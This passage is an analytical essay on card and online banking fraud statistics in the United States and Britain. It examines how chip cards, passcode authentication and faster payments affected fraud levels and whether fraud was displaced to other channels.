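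The no-PIN networks handled 53% of in-person debit spending in 2023, and the other networks handled 47%. Applying those weights to every year gives a combined counterfeit rate of about 6.3 basis points in 2015 and 5.3 in 2023, a fall of a sixth. With lost-or-stolen fraud included, the rate rose from about 7.6 to 8.9. For debit cards, the American switch to chips brought a small gain against counterfeiting but none against in-person fraud overall.

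### Why chips did less in America

Criminals can still copy the magnetic stripe on a chip card. They write the stolen stripe data onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip and use it at a chip terminal. The terminal can't read the chip, so it accepts a swipe instead, which the industry calls a fallback transaction. The issuer can decline it, but often doesn't, because genuine chips also fail. Criminals can also use copied cards at shops that never upgraded their terminals. Petrol stations did not face the liability rule until October 2020, five years after other shops, and criminals often fit skimmers to their pumps.

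By 2022, chip cards were used at chip terminals in nearly 90% of in-person purchases with credit and ordinary debit cards, up from less than 5% in 2015. In western Europe the figure was almost 100%. Counterfeit fraud may be concentrated in the remaining tenth of purchases. If all counterfeit fraud on the no-PIN networks took place there, an overall rate of 8 basis points would mean roughly 80 basis points, or 0.8%, on those purchases.

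Hayashi suggests that more skimming may partly explain the rise in counterfeit fraud up to 2021, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The evidence for more skimming is a surge in skimmed cards that FICO recorded in 2022 and 2023, when counterfeit fraud fell on the no-PIN networks. It rose on the PIN networks, which would make sense if criminals were recording PINs as well as copying the stripes. Skimming may have risen earlier without showing up in FICO's figures, but nobody has shown that it did.

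Britain probably has lower counterfeit losses than the United States because its shops and issuers accept swipes less often. A writer for the Atlanta Fed instead blames the stripe, which is still on every American card, but admits to having no data that could prove it. The writer also credits Britain's low losses partly to cards without stripes. Those cards can't fully explain the difference, because criminals used copied stripes in 18,477 cases of fraud on British cards in 2025.

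The rise in lost-or-stolen fraud has a simpler explanation. Most countries introduced chips and PINs together, but American credit cards and the no-PIN debit networks kept signatures, then stopped requiring them in 2018, so a thief with a stolen card no longer had to forge one. Some PIN networks also began to allow small purchases without a PIN. Sullivan had warned in 2013 that fraud on lost and stolen cards might rise if American banks kept accepting signatures, and that magnetic stripes would remain a source of counterfeits as long as cards had them.

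### Why the card networks reported bigger falls

Visa announced in 2019 that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters since September 2015 at American shops that had moved to chip terminals. This is compatible with Hayashi's flat series because Visa counted only the shops that had upgraded. A Visa executive explained in PYMNTS's *Visa's Take On The EMV Chargeback Debate* that counterfeiting moves from shops and issuers with chips to those without them.

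Suppose two groups of shops each lose $100 million a year to counterfeit cards, and one group installs chip terminals. Its losses fall by three-quarters, to $25 million. If the criminals make up the difference at the other shops, losses there rise to $175 million and the total stays at $200 million. In reality, some of the fraud probably disappeared, since in-person fraud across all American cards fell by about a quarter in the first year.

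Visa's claim also covered credit cards, which are not in Hayashi's debit series, and was about dollars lost, not the share of spending lost. The period it covered ended before 2021, when the fraud rate on no-PIN debit was back above its 2015 level.

Shops' own records gave a third view of the same events. Before October 2015, the issuer usually paid for counterfeit fraud in a shop. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that issuers could afterwards pass the cost to a shop without a chip terminal through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If such a shop relied on its own chargeback records, it would have seen counterfeit fraud rise from almost nothing, even if criminals had not changed what they did.

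### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

A before-and-after reading assumes that nothing else changed. The usual remedy is to take a group that adopted the defence and a similar group that didn't, and subtract one change from the other:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The second bracket stands for what would have happened to the adopters anyway. All American debit networks adopted chips, so this method can't isolate the chip's effect in Hayashi's data. It can estimate what the PIN adds by treating the PIN networks as the adopters.

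The estimated effect of PINs on counterfeit fraud depends heavily on the final year. Between 2015 and 2017 the PIN networks' rate rose by 1.2 basis points while the other rate fell by 2.4, so PINs appear to have raised the fraud rate by 3.6 basis points. If the comparison ends in 2021, they appear to have lowered it by 1.6. If it ends in 2023, they appear to have had no effect, because both rates were 1.0 lower than in 2015. In percentage terms the PIN networks' rate still fell more by 2023, by 31% compared with 11%, because it started much lower. This is weak evidence that PINs reduce counterfeiting once cards have chips.

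The result is more robust for lost-or-stolen fraud, which is where one would expect a PIN to help. The rate of this fraud rose by 2.4 basis points more on the no-PIN networks than on the PIN networks up to 2021, and by 2.1 more up to 2023.

Even so, the comparison between the two kinds of network is imperfect. The Federal Reserve Board notes that they are becoming harder to tell apart, as PIN networks let some purchases through without a PIN and other networks sometimes ask for one. Fraud also moves from one kind to the other, which exaggerates the difference, because a thief with a copied card and no PIN will look for a shop that doesn't ask for one. Fraud moves between countries in the same way, so Britain's losses depended on which of its neighbours still accepted magnetic stripes.

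Prepaid cards seem to offer a way to compare partial with full chip adoption. Only 60% of in-person prepaid purchases used a chip in 2022. In 2023, counterfeit fraud losses on the large banks' prepaid cards were 53.6 basis points of all spending, compared with 3.1 for debit cards on the no-PIN networks and 2.0 on the PIN networks. The difference in chip use may not explain the whole gap.

One way to check is to compare lost-or-stolen fraud, which chips do not prevent. The rate on prepaid cards was 272.7 basis points, about 140 times the debit rates. Prepaid cards must therefore be riskier for some reason other than chips, perhaps who issues or holds them. That reason could also account for much of the counterfeit gap.

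The four countries also differ in ways other than their cards. Hayashi (2019) found that in-person fraud in the United States was still well above that in the other three countries after it moved to chips. Hayashi suggests that fewer safeguards and a different mix of purchases might help explain this. The later comparisons also use only debit cards for the United States but credit and debit cards combined for the other countries.

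Sullivan's forecast shows how misleading such a comparison can be. In 2009 card fraud was 0.110% of spending in the United States and 0.067% in France, so Sullivan estimated that American losses could fall by as much as 40% if the country followed the European pattern. Instead, the fraud rate on large banks' debit cards rose from 0.078% in 2011 to 0.176% in 2023. Online purchases account for much of the rise, but so does the decision to adopt the chip without the PIN, which was visible in advance.

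A flat fraud rate does not show that chips failed, because counterfeiting was growing before American cards had them. Between 2006 and 2010, its share of fraud rose from 29% to 41% on signed debit purchases and from 21% to 44% on PIN transactions, including cash withdrawals. Other countries were also making their machines reject copied magnetic stripes, which left the United States as one of the best places to use them. Without chips, the fraud rate on no-PIN transactions might have doubled by 2021 instead of returning to 9 basis points. No data can settle this, because every large American network switched to chips at about the same time.

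According to the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the British card industry's figures also left out losses to customers whom the bank refused to refund, counting only losses to banks and shops. An industry representative confirmed this in 2007. Banks often argued that a purchase made with the right PIN must be the customer's fault, even though researchers had found ways to trick terminals into accepting a wrong one. Some of the early fall in British lost-and-stolen fraud may therefore come from leaving out these customers' losses. The blog's only evidence of the scale is a count of 483,666 complaints to financial firms about disputed charges in the first half of 2012, which probably includes many arguments over ordinary bank fees.

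## Checking whether fraud moved: online card purchases after chip cards

Chips do not protect online purchases, so criminals shut out of shops could move online. In 2007, the year after British shops finished moving to chip and PIN, card-not-present fraud rose by 37%, its largest rise in seven years. American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud* reported that observers blamed the new cards for sending criminals to the internet, where security was weaker. If they were right, the fall in shop fraud overstates defenders' gains.

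### How to recognise displacement

Displacement is the movement of crime from a protected target to a less protected one. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) lists six kinds. A criminal can switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime, or a new criminal can replace one who gives up. A gang that can no longer use copied cards in Leeds might take them to a country without chip readers, or might buy stolen card numbers to use online instead.

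Criminals can cancel out the gains from a defence by switching to less protected targets. From 1970, new cars sold in Britain had to have steering locks. New cars' share of all stolen cars fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but total car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves took older cars instead. *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*, from the American Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, at least in the short run.

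Researchers usually do not find displacement after crime prevention projects. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of such projects. Researchers had checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's own targets, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. But nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving to another place, so the results may not apply well to fraud. The guide also warns that offenders who want money are more likely than others to look for new targets, and that researchers may miss a switch to internet fraud.

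Criminals also need the skills and contacts to switch to a different kind of fraud. In *Counterfeiting credit cards*, Mativat and Tremblay (1997) studied a wave of counterfeiting in Montreal between 1992 and 1994, after compact machines for encoding and embossing cards came on the market. They expected people who used stolen cards to move into counterfeiting, but few did, because the extra profit was too small and many who might have switched lacked the right connections, mainly ethnic ones. Levi and Handley cite this study as a reason to doubt that criminals move easily from one card fraud to another.

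If chips displaced fraud to the internet, online fraud should have risen soon after chips arrived, and the criminals whom chips shut out should have been able to commit it. It should also have grown faster than online shopping, since otherwise the growth in shopping could explain the increase. In a review of the evidence, the criminologist Hesseling warns that researchers who neglect such other causes may overestimate displacement.

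### The accounts for Britain, 2004 to 2011

British card issuers published losses by type of fraud throughout this period. The table adds up losses from the three types that chip and PIN should reduce: fraud on counterfeit cards, lost or stolen cards, and cards that thieves intercept in the mail. The figures come from Electronic Payments International for 2004 and 2005, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) for 2006 to 2010, and Finextra for 2011.

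| Year | Three types chip and PIN should reduce | Fall since 2004 | Card-not-present fraud | Rise since 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £317.0m | – | £150.8m | – |
| 2005 | £225.8m | £91.2m | £183.2m | £32.4m |
| 2006 | £182.5m | £134.5m | £212.7m | £61.9m |
| 2007 | £210.7m | £106.3m | £290.5m | £139.7m |
| 2008 | £234.1m | £82.9m | £328.4m | £177.6m |
| 2009 | £135.5m | £181.5m | £266.4m | £115.6m |
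| 2010 | £100.4m | £216.6m | £226.9m | £76.1m |
| 2011 | £97.6m | £219.4m | £220.9m | £70.1m |

For every £1 fall in losses from the three older frauds, card-not-present losses had risen by 46p by 2006, £2.14 by 2008 and 32p by 2011. An analyst using data only up to 2008, when card-not-present fraud made up 54% of all card losses, would have concluded that chips had made matters worse. By 2011, however, at least two-thirds of the fall in the older frauds had not reappeared as fraud on remote purchases.

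Displacement cannot easily explain the whole rise to 2008. By then the three older frauds were only £82.9 million below their 2004 level. Even if all of that had moved to remote purchases, it would account for 47% of the £177.6 million increase. The maximum could be higher, because the older frauds might have kept growing without chips. Counterfeit losses rose by 17% in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK*.

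Another approach is to compare card-not-present fraud with its earlier growth. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reports a rise of 243% from 2001 to 2008, which implies losses of about £96 million in 2001. Losses then grew by about 16% a year up to 2004. At that rate they would have reached £277 million in 2008, £52 million below the actual figure, so displacement would explain about 29% of the rise since 2004. But the roll-out began in October 2003, so the 2004 figure may already include some displaced fraud. If the projection uses only the growth from 2001 to 2003, £104 million of the 2008 losses is unexplained, half of the rise since 2003.

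Both estimates ignore the growth in shopping. APACS, the payments trade body of the time, pointed out that online shopping grew by 524% from 2001 to 2008, more than twice the percentage growth in card-not-present fraud. That comparison is flawed because only the fraud figure includes orders by phone and post. Levi and Handley give estimates that the internet accounted for about 12.5% of card-not-present fraud in 2000, or roughly £9 million. American Banker put its share at about three-quarters in 2007, or £218 million. By these estimates, internet fraud grew about 24-fold while online sales grew nearly tenfold, from £3.5 billion to £34 billion. Some of the internet fraud probably replaced phone fraud, though, as shoppers and criminals moved online.

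A fairer test compares all remote fraud with all remote spending. According to Home of Direct Commerce, APACS found that losses fell as a share of remote spending from 0.7% in 2004 to 0.5% in 2006. Losses in 2006 were £212.7 million, which implies remote spending of about £43 billion. At the 2004 rate, losses would have been about £300 million. So in the main years of the roll-out, remote fraud grew more slowly than remote shopping, and the growth in shopping could account for all of the growth in fraud. Fraud displaced by chip cards may still have kept the rate from falling further.

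The timing doesn't fit simple displacement either. Losses on stolen and intercepted cards fell most in 2005 and 2006, when growth in card-not-present fraud was slowing, from 24% in 2004 to 21% in 2005 and 16% in 2006. Card-not-present fraud jumped in 2007, the same year that counterfeit losses rose by 46%. Counterfeit losses halved in 2009, which should have sent more criminals online, but card-not-present losses fell by £62 million. Card-not-present losses rose by 36% between 2011 and 2013, to £301.1 million according to Finextra's *Fraud losses on UK cards on the up*, although British shops had introduced no comparable new defence.

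Counterfeiters could also use copied cards abroad, which was easier than switching to online fraud because it took the same skills and equipment. American Banker reports that counterfeit losses in British shops fell from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million in 2007. Subtracting those figures from total counterfeit losses shows that losses elsewhere, mostly abroad, rose from £24 million to £113 million over the same period. Counterfeiters therefore gained £89 million elsewhere, more than making up for the £75 million they lost in British shops, until foreign terminals could read chips too.

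There is less evidence that criminals moved to card identity theft, the industry's term for opening or taking over card accounts in other people's names. An Experian consultant told Tavan, a trade journalist, that fraudsters "migrated to identity fraud" when chip and PIN came in. But losses from card identity theft were lower in 2005, 2006 and 2007 than in 2004, and at their peak in 2008 they were only £10.5 million above the 2004 level.

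Displacement into remote purchases probably explains about a third of the rise to 2008, though the evidence is consistent with anything from none to half. The industry's forecast for 2005, which Levi and Handley published in 2002, is a reason to think there was some displacement. It put total card fraud at about £450 million, close to the actual £439.4 million. But it also had card-not-present fraud falling steadily after 2003, when in fact it kept growing, and counterfeiting perhaps twice as large as fraud on lost and stolen cards, when in fact the two were almost equal. Displacement would move fraud between categories without changing the total much, which could explain why the forecast was right about the total and wrong about its parts, although that could also be luck.

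Card-not-present losses fell by a third between 2008 and 2011, even though online shopping grew from £41.2 billion in 2008 to £54 billion (Jones, 2012) in 2010. The industry credited 3-D Secure, the system behind Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode, in which the card's issuer asks the shopper for a password at checkout. Shops had resisted it for fear of losing sales, since customers already abandoned about half of web purchases before paying. By 2008 about 25 million British cardholders had signed up, up from 10 million a year earlier. But Light Blue Touchpaper reports that some banks changed their terms at the same time to make customers liable for payments that 3-D Secure had approved. The published figures left out those losses, so part of the fall may only reflect losses shifted to customers.

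### The American exception

If chip cards push fraud into remote purchases, remote fraud in the US should have surged after the October 2015 switch to chips. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no surge on debit cards. On no-PIN networks, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before most shops had chip terminals. It then rose by less than 2 basis points up to 2017 and by slightly more than 2 up to 2019. On PIN networks, the rate quadrupled from 2.1 to 8.5 basis points before the switch, then rose by less than 3 basis points and fell back.

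Hayashi suggests that American criminals had little reason to move online, because they could still copy magnetic stripes and use stolen cards without a PIN. This explanation fits the decade as a whole better than the years just after the change to chip cards. Counterfeiting on the no-PIN networks fell by more than a quarter between 2015 and 2017 before it recovered. Counterfeiters had the most reason to move online in those years, yet remote fraud rose more slowly than in the two years before.

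Hayashi also suggests that American shops and banks already had good defences for remote purchases, because online shopping was much larger by 2015 than it had been when other countries adopted chips. As evidence, Hayashi notes that remote fraud rates stayed above 20 basis points in Australia until 2019 and in France until 2020, higher than in the United States. But those rates cover both credit and debit cards, while the American rate covers only debit. The rate for all American cards was 18.7 basis points in 2016, so at least part of the gap comes from the choice of cards. American shops were also slow to adopt 3-D Secure. Hayashi lacks the data needed to test this explanation properly, namely which shops had which defences.

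Data on all American cards, including credit cards, look much more like displacement. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, surveyed the card networks for the Federal Reserve:

| All US cards | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| In-person fraud rate | 12.2 basis points | 9.3 basis points |
| Remote fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
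| Remote fraud rate | 15.5 basis points | 18.7 basis points |

If in-person and remote fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, growth in spending would have raised in-person fraud to about $3.79 billion in 2016 and remote fraud to about $3.77 billion. Actual in-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower, and remote fraud was $0.80 billion higher. By this estimate, about 90% of the fraud that disappeared from shops reappeared in remote purchases within a year.

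That is probably too high, because remote fraud rates were already rising, by about 1.3 basis points a year on no-PIN debit between 2013 and 2015. If the rate for all cards would have risen by the same amount anyway, the excess falls to about $0.48 billion, or 54% of the reduction in shop fraud. The survey covers only two years, so it cannot show the earlier trend for all cards.

Credit cards may explain why the two studies disagree. Between 2015 and 2016, the overall fraud rate fell from 9.6 to 9.2 basis points on debit cards but rose from 17.0 to 17.1 on credit cards. Criminals who buy stolen card numbers can choose credit cards, and Hayashi's debit series would not show that shift. The American case therefore weakens the claim that chips always cause a surge in remote fraud, but it is not good evidence that fraud stayed where it was.

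Remote fraud on American debit cards doesn't seem to have surged later either. The Federal Reserve Board puts the overall fraud rate on large banks' no-PIN debit purchases at 17.9 basis points in 2023. Since 38% of that spending was in person, with a fraud rate of 14.2, the remote rate must have been about 20. For 2019, Hayashi's figures for the losses of shops, banks and cardholders add up to about 21. Hayashi also cites an industry study by Pulse, one of the PIN networks, in which the average remote rate rose from 26.1 in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, but that average gives a small bank the same weight as a large one.

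### Strong customer authentication

Europe responded to remote fraud by requiring the payer identity checks that 3-D Secure had offered as an option. The rule, known as strong customer authentication, calls for two proofs of identity from different categories: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Where it applies, a stolen card number alone is not enough to make a purchase. Exceptions include small contactless payments and payments that a bank judges low-risk. In 2024, 40% of electronic card payments in the European Economic Area (EEA) went through strong customer authentication.

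The EBA and ECB report that the card fraud rate was about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA, where the rule may not apply, than on domestic payments. They take this and similar comparisons as a sign that the rule works.

The passcode rule probably does reduce fraud, but the factor of 17 overstates its effect. Most domestic card payments are made in person with a chip, and fraud on those is rare. Payments to shops on other continents include many more online purchases, and they were riskier before the rule existed. If they had always been ten times as risky, the rule would account only for the increase from ten times to 17, and would have cut domestic fraud by about 41%. Criminals who are asked for a passcode at a European shop can also try a shop elsewhere, which raises the foreign rate and exaggerates the rule's effect further. UK Finance's figures for British-issued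 cards show no lasting move of this kind, since losses abroad fell from £170.7 million in 2019 to £149.8 million in 2025, despite a rise in 2024.

Bank transfers in the same report seem to show the opposite. Transfers that went through strong customer authentication had a higher fraud rate than those that did not. The likely reason, which the EBA and ECB also give, is that banks apply the check to larger and riskier payments, so the two groups already differed before the check.

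A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A bank handles 100,000 transfers to payees its customers have paid before, and one is fraudulent. It also handles 100,000 transfers to new payees, of which 20 would be fraudulent without a check. The bank checks only the transfers to new payees and stops half of those frauds. Fraud is now ten times as common among the checked transfers as among the unchecked ones, even though the check prevented ten frauds. Checks on transfers also miss some fraud because a customer deceived by a criminal will pass them honestly.

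The best solution would be to compare similar payments before and after the rule, but the EU's full series starts too late for that. Its card fraud rate was 0.026% in the first half of 2022 and 0.031% in the second half of 2024. France's remote fraud rate fell at about the time the rule arrived, but so did the rate in Australia, which the rule doesn't cover.

British figures go back further. Britain kept the European rule after leaving the EU, and online shops had until March 2022 to comply. The table uses UK Finance data on remote purchases and card identity theft.

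| Year | Card-not-present losses | Cases | Average loss | Card identity theft losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £432.3m | 1.44m | £300 | £40.0m |
| 2018 | £506.4m | 2.05m | £247 | £47.3m |
| 2019 | £470.2m | 2.16m | £218 | £37.7m |
| 2021 | £412.5m | 2.43m | £170 | £26.3m |
| 2023 | £360.5m | 2.13m | £169 | £79.1m |
| 2025 | £423.5m | 3.20m | £132 | £54.0m |

Between 2021 and 2023, the years on either side of the British deadline, card-not-present losses fell by £52.0 million while losses from card identity theft rose by £52.8 million. Part of that rise came from criminals taking over existing card accounts, where losses grew from £15.4 million to £47.4 million. The timing is consistent with criminals switching from one fraud to the other, as are the skills involved, since both frauds rely on stolen personal details. Between 2023 and 2025, card identity theft losses fell by £25.1 million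 and card-not-present losses rose by £63.0 million.

The near-perfect match may be a coincidence, and banks may have changed how they classify some cases. Still, anyone crediting the rule with the £52 million fall in remote fraud should consider the combined total for the two categories, which was £438.8 million in 2021 and £439.6 million in 2023.

### How criminals got past the passcode

For many online purchases, the second proof of identity is a one-time passcode that the bank sends to the customer's phone. A criminal with a stolen card number can start a purchase to trigger the passcode, then phone the customer and pretend to be from the bank's fraud team. If the customer reads out the code, the payment goes through. A passcode that lets the criminal add the card to a digital wallet can be worth more, because the wallet may then work for several purchases.

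Criminologists would call this a change of method. Criminals still want to spend money from someone else's card, but they now have to persuade the cardholder as well as steal the number. That takes different skills from copying cards, and the Montreal study suggests many of the old offenders may not have them. The card statistics cannot show whether the same people adapted or new ones replaced them.

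Card-not-present cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025, 50% more than in 2023. Nobody publishes how many involved a passcode. Losses in 2025 were the highest since 2020 but 2% below those in 2016, or more than a quarter below after adjusting for inflation.

UK Finance credits passcodes and strong customer authentication with reducing the average loss per case from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. These measures cannot be the whole cause, because about a third of the fall had happened by 2018, before the authentication rule took effect. The average barely changed between 2021 and 2023, when online shops had to comply, but fell by more than a fifth over the next two years as cases rose sharply. A growing number of small thefts would lower the average even if banks were no better at limiting large ones.

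## Tracing a new channel from launch: online and mobile banking

Chips and passcodes made an existing way of paying safer, whereas online banking gave customers and thieves a new way into accounts at the same time. The consultancy BCG wrote in 2026 that the arrival of online banking led to an explosion of fraud and scams in some markets, and offered this as a precedent for what AI agents may do. BCG names no market and gives no figures, but banks in Britain and the Netherlands published their losses for long enough to test the claim.

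British banks put accounts on the web in the late 1990s, but the first annual loss figure, £12 million, is for 2004. Annual losses before then were probably no higher than the £23 million lost in 2005, which iTnews' *Web banking fraud losses double in U.K* describes as a record.

### Phishing and malware, 2004 to 2009

The first thieves relied on phishing. They sent emails that seemed to come from the bank and linked to a copy of its website, where customers typed in their passwords. The thieves then logged in to the real site and sent the money to a mule's account. iTnews attributes the 2005 rise to more numerous and more sophisticated phishing scams, and Virus Bulletin's *UK bankers show 44% rise in online theft* (2007) gives the same cause for 2006.

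The table shows annual losses as the industry first published them, next to the higher figures in *Fraud the Facts 2019*. The 2007 figure is calculated from the 132% rise that APACS, the payments trade body, reported for 2008.

| Year | First published | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £12m | – |
| 2005 | £23.2m | – |
| 2006 | £33.5m | – |
| 2007 | £22.6m | – |
| 2008 | £52.5m | – |
| 2009 | £59.7m | – |
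| 2010 | £46.6m | £63.7m |
| 2011 | £35.4m | £51.2m |
| 2012 | £39.6m | £57.0m |

Small totals like these swing easily. *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (Pinsent Masons, 2005) reports losses of £14.5 million in the first half of 2005, which leaves £8.7 million for the second half. The average theft in 2012 was about £3,500, so a few busy gangs could change the total by £10 million by stealing from fewer than 3,000 accounts.

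By 2008 criminals were also infecting customers' computers with malware. New Business' *Money lost to online banking fraud more than doubles in 2008* (2009) describes keylogging, which records what the customer types, including passwords. Banks could counter password theft with one-time codes. The customer puts a bank card into a hand-held reader, enters the PIN and types the code the reader displays into the website. A thief who has only the password can't produce the code.

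Malware writers found a way round this too. The Maatschappelijk Overleg Betalingsverkeer, a Dutch payments forum chaired by the central bank, described the method in its report covering 2011. While the customer is banking, the malware adds a payment that the customer cannot see. The customer enters genuine codes and approves the hidden payment along with the real ones. A code that depends on the payee's account number would stop this, provided that the customer checks the number. Otherwise the bank has to notice that the payment looks unusual.

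### Faster Payments and the rise of 2008

Losses more than doubled in 2008, the year Britain launched Faster Payments, and the new system may have contributed. When transfers took days, a bank could sometimes stop one before the mule withdrew the cash, but once they took seconds, the mule could be at a cash machine before anyone noticed.

Half-yearly figures help to separate the launch from other causes. The industry published first-half figures, and subtracting them from the annual totals gives the second-half figures.

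| Half-year | Online banking losses |
|---|---|
| First half 2007 | £7.5m |
| Second half 2007 | £15.1m |
| First half 2008 | £25.2m |
| Second half 2008 | £27.3m |
| First half 2009 | £39.0m |
| Second half 2009 | £20.7m |

Faster Payments opened at the end of May 2008, so it operated for only about five weeks of the first half of that year. By then losses had already more than tripled in a year. APACS made a similar argument in a press release reproduced in MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, saying that the new service probably had no effect because losses in the two halves of 2008 were about equal.

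That argument works only with the revised figure. *Online banking fraud explodes in the UK* (2008) gives £21.4 million for the first half, as APACS first announced it. East & Partners' *GBP39 million lost in online fraud* (2009) gives a revised £25.2 million for the same six months. Losses rose by 45% after the launch if the first figure is used, and by 8% if the second is. APACS also represented the banks that ran the new service, so it had a reason to prefer the smaller increase.

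Phishing is a strong rival explanation. Pinsent Masons' *UK banking fraud losses rise* (2008) reports more than 20,000 phishing websites in the first half of 2008, up by over 180% on a year earlier, and APACS also blamed malware. The low starting point also exaggerates the 132% rise in losses from 2007 to 2008. Losses had fallen by a third in 2007, for unclear reasons, and the 2008 total was 57% higher than in 2006.

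Faster Payments could still have contributed to the jump in early 2009, as more customers came to use it. But of the £31.5 million rise from the first half of 2007 to the first half of 2009, £17.7 million came before or within weeks of the launch. Faster transfers could therefore explain at most 44% of the rise, and malware probably accounts for some of that. Losses then almost halved in the second half of 2009 while the service kept running. These figures do not show that Faster Payments caused the surge, though faster transfers may make theft easier to complete.

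### The fall of 2010 and 2011, in two versions

Phishing attacks increased by 21% in 2010 and by 80% in 2011, to about 2.2 times their 2009 number. Losses fell in both years, by 41% in total on the first-published figures, so the loss per phishing attack dropped by nearly three-quarters. This ratio is only a rough guide because malware gangs took some of the money, but it suggests that defences were improving even as attacks increased.

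The industry credited customers' anti-virus software and the banks' own detection software for the 2010 fall, according to PYMNTS. Finextra also credits the hand-held devices for the 2011 fall. Some fraud moved to the telephone, where callers tricked customers into revealing their security details. Telephone banking losses rose from about £12.1 million in 2009 to £16.7 million in 2011, offsetting about a fifth of the fall in online losses.

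The restated figures are 37–45% higher for the three years in which both versions exist. *Fraud the Facts 2019* does not explain the difference, but it notes that the industry began collecting data on these losses in June 2009. The older figures may therefore come from a different method or set of banks.

Combining the original and restated figures produces false trends. Comparing the original £59.7 million for 2009 with the restated £63.7 million for 2010 shows a 7% rise, when losses actually fell by about 22%. King calculates a 137% rise from 2011 to 2017 using the restated 2011 figure of £51.2 million. The original figure of £35.4 million would give a 243% rise.

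If the 2009 figure needs the same correction as the figures for the next three years, it would be roughly £80–85 million, about the same as in 2014. The £52.6 million that banks lost in 2025 is only slightly below the published 2009 figure, but about 60% below the corrected figure after adjusting for inflation.

### From malware to deception, 2012 to 2021

*Fraud the Facts 2019* and UK Finance's 2026 report together give a continuous series from 2012. The mobile banking figures begin in 2015 and cover banking apps but not websites opened on a phone.

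| Year | Online losses | Online cases | Mobile losses | Mobile cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | £57.0m | 16,400 | – | – |
| 2013 | £58.8m | 13,800 | – | – |
| 2014 | £81.4m | 16,000 | – | – |
| 2015 | £133.5m | 19,700 | £2.8m | 2,200 |
| 2016 | £101.8m | 20,100 | £5.7m | 2,800 |
| 2017 | £121.2m | 21,700 | £6.5m | 3,400 |
| 2018 | £123.0m | 20,900 | £7.9m | 3,000 |
| 2019 | £111.8m | 25,800 | £15.2m | 6,900 |
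| 2020 | £159.7m | 56,000 | £21.6m | 10,200 |
| 2021 | £158.3m | 72,600 | £25.8m | 11,300 |
| 2022 | £114.1m | 32,000 | £34.2m | 12,400 |
| 2023 | £88.7m | 13,700 | £45.5m | 20,000 |
| 2024 | £77.8m | 9,200 | £49.0m | 20,900 |
| 2025 | £52.6m | 9,600 | £43.9m | 25,200 |

Online losses more than doubled between 2012 and 2015, but cases rose by only a fifth. Thieves were taking about £6,800 from each account by 2015, nearly twice as much as in 2012. The cause of this rise is less clear than the causes of earlier rises.

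Online banking losses fell by a quarter in 2016, even though the share of all attempted unauthorised fraud that banks stopped also fell, from 70% to 64%. The industry's explanation, reported in Professional Security (2017), is that criminals gave up malware attacks on online banking, which the banks' systems were catching, and turned to scams on customers, often posing as well-known companies. The failed malware attacks had been inflating the prevention rate, so it fell when they stopped.

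The pandemic brought the largest jump in cases. UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2021* (2021) reports that the pandemic strengthened a trend towards tricking people directly to get round the banks' security. Based on the prevented-fraud figures for online, mobile and telephone banking together, criminals tried to steal about £420 million in 2019 and £591 million in 2020, an increase of 41%. They succeeded in stealing 36% of this in 2019 and 33% in 2020. Banks were therefore no worse at stopping attacks, and losses rose because criminals tried to steal much more.

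The decline since then came first from criminals attempting less, perhaps because lockdowns had ended, and then from banks stopping a larger share of attempts. In 2022 the total that criminals tried to steal fell by 40%, to £337 million, while the share they succeeded in stealing rose to 48%. By 2025 the attempted total was about the same as in 2022, but the successful share had dropped to 30%. Both conclusions depend on the banks' own estimates of what they prevented.

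### When customers move to an app

UK Finance says a fall in online fraud is to be expected as fewer people use the channel. The annual total cannot show how much of the fall this explains. If half of all customers stopped banking through a website and fraud also halved, the remaining customers would be no safer.

Combining the mobile and online figures removes most of this problem, since customers who leave the website mainly go to the app. Combined losses fell from £184.1 million in 2021 to £96.5 million in 2025. Mobile losses rose by £18.1 million while online losses fell by £105.7 million, so at most 17% of the online fall could be losses that moved to the app. Telephone banking losses also halved, to £7.9 million, helped by voice-recognition software and declining use.

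The combined figure still excludes authorised fraud, which caused more than five times as much loss as all remote banking fraud in 2025.

Mobile banking shows a rise and fall more clearly, because there are some figures for how many people used it. The share of British adults using a banking app rose from a third in 2015 to 48% in 2018, while losses nearly tripled, so the loss per user almost doubled. Losses then grew almost sixfold by 2023. Even if every adult had been using an app by then, the loss per user would have been more than two and a half times its 2018 level. Part of that increase came from people moving larger sums by phone.

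Loss per user began to fall in 2024, dropping by about 14% as the number of regular users grew by more than a quarter and losses rose by 8%. Total losses fell for the first time in 2025, even though cases reached a record. UK Finance credits better security in the apps, but also notes that people use them to send smaller amounts. The average theft fell from about £2,350 in 2024 to £1,740 in 2025.

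The app also gave banks new evidence to check, such as whether someone is using the customer's usual phone and types or swipes as that customer normally does. These checks work best against a stranger with stolen details, and less well when the real customer has been deceived.

### The Netherlands

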